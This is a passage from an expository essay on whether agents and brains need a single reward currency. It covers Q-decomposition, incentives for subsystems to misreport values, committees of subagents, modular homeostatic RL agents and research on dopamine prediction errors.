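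Suppose the agent breaks the tie by eating. The food subsystem then learns a value of 9 for waiting one step before eating, and the water subsystem learns a value of 0. The total for waiting settles at 9, the true value of a meal one step later, and the agent keeps eating immediately.

The general proof is almost as short. When every subsystem predicts the same next action $a'$, the separate predictions add up to

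$$\sum_j Q_j(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\Big[r + \gamma \sum_j Q_j(s',a')\Big]$$

The arbitrator always picks the $a'$ with the highest sum, so the right-hand side contains the maximum of the sum instead of the sum of separate maxima. A single learner with the total reward would have to satisfy the same equation, and its only solution is the value of the best policy.

The proof assumes that every subsystem observes the full state. A water subsystem that can't observe predators can't predict when the arbitrator will flee, so its estimates may be wrong and the guarantee no longer holds. This assumption conflicts with one of the main reasons for dividing the agent up, which was to let each subsystem ignore most of the world.

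Laroche and colleagues tested how much this matters in a simplified version of the video game Pac-Man. The maze has 76 positions, 75 of which may hold a fruit worth 1, and touching either of two ghosts gives −10. Each fruit position had its own subsystem, which observed only where the agent was and whether the fruit was still there. Each of these subsystems therefore had 152 states, compared with about 10²⁸ for the whole game. When each subsystem learned as if it were in charge, with a discount factor of 0.9, the agent went to the middle of the maze and stood there until a ghost came too close. When each subsystem instead predicted the arbitrator's choices as well as it could from what it observed, the agent learned a nearly optimal policy. Learning always settled in their experiments, even though the guarantee didn't apply.

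The first version also did well with the discount factor cut to 0.4, until the researchers added random noise to the rewards. The subsystems then lost track of distant fruits, and the agent did worse than the one that predicted the arbitrator's choices, even when the predicting agent's noise had 100 times the variance. A third option is for each subsystem to assume that future actions will be random. This avoids the waiting problem but makes the agent too cautious. It would not cross a bridge, for example, because a random walker would probably fall off.

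Dividing up the task can make learning easier even when the resulting values are wrong. In a smaller experiment, Laroche and colleagues trained neural networks on 1,000 examples from a 5 by 5 grid with five fruits. With perfect estimates, an agent would have collected the fruit faster using the true value of the best route than using the sum of the subsystems' values. But with so few examples, the networks learned the subsystems' values more accurately, so the agent using their sum was faster.

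### When a subsystem gains by exaggerating

The animal can wait forever even when each subsystem's estimate is correct for the future it assumes. A subsystem might also come to report values that are too high because high reports bring it more reward. In the orchard example, the animal goes to the meadow when the reports are accurate, and the food subsystem gets 6. If that subsystem reports 20 for the orchard instead of 10, the orchard's sum rises to 22 and the animal goes there, so the subsystem gets 10. The water subsystem could respond by exaggerating the value of the stream, and soon the reports would contain no useful information.

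Q-decomposition doesn't by itself give subsystems an incentive to misreport their values, because learning pulls each subsystem's estimates towards the returns it actually receives. The incentive arises if a subsystem learns to choose whichever report earns it the most reward. Having the subsystems vote doesn't solve this problem. The philosopher Allan Gibbard proved in 1973 that with three or more possible outcomes, any deterministic voting rule either lets one voter decide alone or sometimes rewards a voter for misstating its preferences.

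One solution is to charge each subsystem for the harm that its report does to the others. If the food subsystem moves the animal from the meadow to the orchard, the water value falls from 6 to 0 and the safety value from 4 to 2. The food subsystem would be charged 8 for a gain of 4, so exaggerating would leave it worse off. Auctions that reward truthful bids work on the same principle. But this solution subtracts a loss of water and safety from a gain in food, so it needs a common unit even more than simple addition does. An agent whose subsystems might exaggerate therefore has a reason to use value as a means of payment that it would not have if their estimates were honest.

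### Whether a committee has one utility function

Subsystems can compete without a central coordinator. Ainslie (2014), in *Selfish goals must compete for the common currency of reward*, comments on a psychological theory in which a person's goals act as autonomous processes and no central self coordinates them. His own theory also explains choice by competition between such processes, which he calls interests, but adds that they survive only if they are rewarded. On this view, a person has a single currency even without a single chooser, because reward determines which subsystems last. Bankruptcy similarly removes subsystems in Holland's and Baum's markets.

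In *Why Subagents?* (2019), part of a debate on the online forum LessWrong, John Wentworth argues that an agent can be safe from exploitation without having a single utility function. It can instead behave like a committee that changes its plan only if no member objects. Each member has its own utility function, and the committee may have no common currency.

Suppose the can-collecting robot has one committee member for each floor, and its possible shifts are (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4). Whichever shift the robot starts with, any change would lower the number for one floor, so that floor's member blocks it. But the committee would replace (4, 4) with (5, 5) if it could. No single utility function fits these choices, for the same reason that the judge who compared harsh and lenient sentences couldn't be indifferent. The robot won't switch in either direction between (10, 0) and either split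 shift, so all three would need the same utility, yet the committee prefers (5, 5) to (4, 4). Nobody can pump money out of the committee, because it accepts no trade that leaves any member worse off.

Wentworth reconsidered this in *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), written with David Lorell. They argue that the members have reason to make a bargain that removes the gaps in their joint preferences. If the robot starts with the split shift, a binding coin toss to choose one floor for the whole shift raises each member's expected number of cans from 4 to 5. A committee that accepts every bargain of this kind ends up choosing as if it were maximising a weighted sum of its members' utilities, with weights that depend on the terms of the bargain.

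The bargain has to be binding, because once the coin has landed, the member for the losing floor would do better to block the result. The members also have to care only about averages, and the people on a neglected floor may not. The argument therefore gives a committee a reason to become a single maximiser under certain conditions, but it doesn't show that a divided committee must lose anything it already has. The committee can protect itself with the same rule that protected the judge, which is never to accept an option worse than one already given up.

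Giving each subsystem a veto over changes is a real alternative to a single scalar reward, since each subsystem only has to evaluate whether a change would be worse by its own values. However, the agent may then keep its current behavior even when a small loss to one subsystem would bring a large gain to another. The designer of an artificial agent can require subsystems to accept such trade-offs from the start, most simply by adding their values into a single number.

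### Four needs with one learner or four

The experiments most often cited in favour of separate learners use this additive rule. In *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives*, Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues (2022) simulated an agent that had to keep four internal levels, comparable to blood sugar or water, close to a target of 5. Each level started at 0.5 and fell by 0.004 at every step. The agent moved around a grid with four resources, each concentrated in a different place, and could see only the squares around it and its own internal levels. It had a single run of 30,000 steps to learn.

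One version of the agent had a single network, and its reward was the amount by which each step reduced an overall measure of need:

$$D = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i (5-h_i)^4}$$

Here $h_i$ is the level of resource $i$ in the agent's body. The other version had four smaller networks, with about the same number of parameters in total. Each was rewarded for reducing its own need, $(5-h_i)^2$, and the arbitrator added up their values for each action.

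The modular agent needed less random exploration than the single learner. The single learner improved as Dulberg and colleagues lengthened the initial period of random moves, up to 10,000 steps. The modular agent matched or outperformed the best single learners with practically no random moves. This is probably because when one subsystem determines the agent's move, the agent can end up in places the other subsystems wouldn't have chosen, and they learn about those places without deliberate exploration.

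Halfway through another experiment, the researchers fixed one of the internal levels at 20, far above anything either agent had experienced. The single learner lost control of the other three levels and didn't clearly recover, while the modular agent kept them steady. *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt* (2023), a later paper by the same group, reports similar advantages in various environments. It also reports that modular agents coped well as the number of needs increased, partly because their internal representations were more efficient.

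The 2022 test of robustness doesn't isolate the effect of having several learners, because the two versions also had different reward formulas. With one level fixed at 20, the sum under the square root in the single learner's formula always contains 15⁴ = 50,625, which is far larger than the terms for the other needs. If another level then moves from 2 below its target to 1.9 below, $D$ falls by only about 0.007. The modular agent's subsystem for that level gets a reward of 4 − 3.61 = 0.39, almost 60 times as much. The single learner may have lost control partly because its reward for looking after the other needs had nearly vanished. A fairer comparison would reward the single learner with the sum of the four separate rewards, which is still a scalar.

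The modular agent also had a common currency. *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a review, describes the group's subagents as competing when the agent selects an action, but the 2022 design settled that competition by addition. All four needs had the same target, starting level and rate of decline, so the agent never had to convert one into another. Dulberg and colleagues suggest that a better arbitrator could be another reinforcement learner that adjusts the weight of each need. That learner would need its own reward, which measured how well the agent was doing overall. Their results are therefore evidence for several learners but not against a single currency.

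### Dopamine neurons that signal different errors

Whether brains have a single teaching signal is now an open question too. The Transmitter's *Reconstructing dopamine's link to reward* traces the standard theory of dopamine to recordings from monkeys in 1997. Dopamine neurons first responded to an unexpected taste of juice or apple. Once the monkeys had learned that a light came before the reward, the neurons responded to the light instead, and their activity dipped if the reward did not come. A temporal-difference error behaves the same way, and researchers came to think of dopamine as one number that the neurons broadcast widely.

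In 2019, Ben Engelhard, Ilana Witten, Nathaniel Daw and colleagues reported results from mice that didn't fit this account. The mice ran through a virtual maze in which towers appeared on the left and right, and they earned water by turning towards the side with more towers. As they ran, some dopamine neurons responded to the towers, some to movement and others to position. When the water came, most of the neurons responded in much the same way.

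A model that Daw, Witten and colleagues published in 2024 explains both findings. The brain predicts reward from many features of a situation, and each dopamine neuron receives only some of them. If neuron $i$ has access to the part $V_i$ of the total prediction, and there are $N$ neurons, its error is

$$\delta_i = \frac{r}{N} + \gamma V_i(s') - V_i(s)$$

Suppose there are two neurons and no discounting. One predicts 2 from the towers and the other predicts 3 from position. A new tower raises the first prediction to 5, so the errors are 3 and 0. If a reward of 10 then ends the trial, each neuron receives half of it, and the errors are 5 − 5 = 0 and 5 − 3 = 2. Added across the two neurons, the errors are 3 at the first step and 2 at the second, the same as a single signal would have carried.

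A tower on the side that is already ahead makes a correct choice more likely, while a tower on the other side makes it less likely. The model therefore predicts that neurons signalling part of a reward error will respond more strongly to towers on the leading side, whereas neurons that merely detect towers would respond equally to both. In the researchers' existing recordings of 303 neurons from 20 mice, the neurons that responded to towers responded much more strongly to those on the leading side. *Pre-existing visual responses in a projection-defined dopamine population explain individual learning trajectories* also finds visual responses in one group of dopamine neurons that fit the model, although it notes that these responses could come from a different part of the brain. Joshua Dudman, a neuroscientist whose group has proposed a rival theory, told The Transmitter that the model fits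 the data only qualitatively.

If the model is right, dopamine neurons don't all send the same signal, but one reward drives them all and their errors add up to one number, so the brain still uses a single currency of value. In a variant where the signals don't mix fully on their way back, different brain regions would learn from different errors. The brain would then have several learners that share one reward.

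Other findings are harder to reconcile with a single teaching signal. In *Dopaminergic responses to identity prediction errors*, Takahashi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) recorded dopamine neurons in rats while changing either the number of drops of a reward or its flavour. The neurons briefly fired more both for extra drops and for a new flavour. The new flavour was meant to be worth as much to the rat as the old one, so the response to it reflects an error in predicting the reward's identity. Such an error could help an animal learn which reward to expect, and the animal could then work out the reward's value from how hungry or thirsty it was.

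Greenstreet, Vergara and colleagues (2025) go further in *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal*, arguing that some dopamine signals teach without representing value. An action prediction error compares the action an animal takes with the action expected in that situation, regardless of the reward that follows. According to The Transmitter, such signals in the tail of the striatum help support movements that have no link to reward or threat. A brain that learns partly from these errors has more than one teaching signal, and one of them doesn't represent value. It might still use a common scale to choose between food and water, and none of these experiments tested that.

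Some researchers want to replace the standard theory. Vijay Namboodiri and colleagues propose that dopamine marks an event as important enough for the animal to look back for its cause, and report that their model predicted dopamine release better than the standard one in 11 experiments. Joe Paton told The Transmitter that his group, in work then unpublished, had repeated the tests and could explain most of the data with versions of the standard theory. In *Explaining dopamine through prediction errors and beyond* (2024), Gershman, Assad and colleagues accept that the original theory is probably too simple, but think a modified idea of prediction error can answer several of the main objections.

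### Drives with lethal limits

*Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* cites the modular agents and the varied dopamine signals as support for keeping objectives separate. But it concedes that having many drives doesn't refute the reward hypothesis. A fixed drive function, such as Dulberg and colleagues' formula for $D$, combines the drives into one scalar, and the state can include whatever changes a drive's importance.

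The critique's main argument is that a drive is a minimum standard to meet, not a quantity to maximise, because an animal dies if its temperature or salt level goes beyond certain limits. In its example, an animal gathers food while keeping its risk of death within a budget. If foraging yields 8 units of food with a 10% risk of death, staying at home yields nothing with no risk, and the budget is 5%, the best policy is to forage half the time. A reward that deducts a fixed penalty for risk can't single out this policy, because the animal should always forage if the penalty is small and never if it is large. At the one penalty where the two options tie, foraging half the time is no better than any other mixture.

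This is an exception to scalar reward because it breaks the independence axiom, as any limit on an average can. It is less clear that animals have such goals, because a limit that is fatal to cross, like one that protects a single patient, isn't a limit on an average. If death ends all future reward, a scalar reward already makes the animal avoid it. An animal whose reward depends on its energy reserves might also forage when they are low and stay at home when they are high, mixing the two behaviors without any budget for risk.

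The critique also argues that evolution has no complete ranking of outcomes. Grass and grasshoppers succeed in different niches, and neither is better than the other. That is true, but an individual animal chooses between actions, not between species. To apply the point to a single animal, the critique relies on theories in which patterns of brain activity multiply, vary and compete within a lifetime. Even if brains work this way, it doesn't follow that the animal can't rank the actions open to it.

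The critique is more helpful on where rewards come from. Theories of homeostasis derive an animal's rewards from its targets for temperature, water and energy. They attribute those targets, and the functions that turn a shortfall into a drive, to evolution. If this is right, it also explains where an animal's common unit of value could come from. The water subsystem can't learn how much its rewards should count against food, but over many generations, animals in which thirst counted for ten times too much would have left fewer descendants. The critique considers this explanation incomplete because evolution presupposes organisms that maintain and reproduce themselves.
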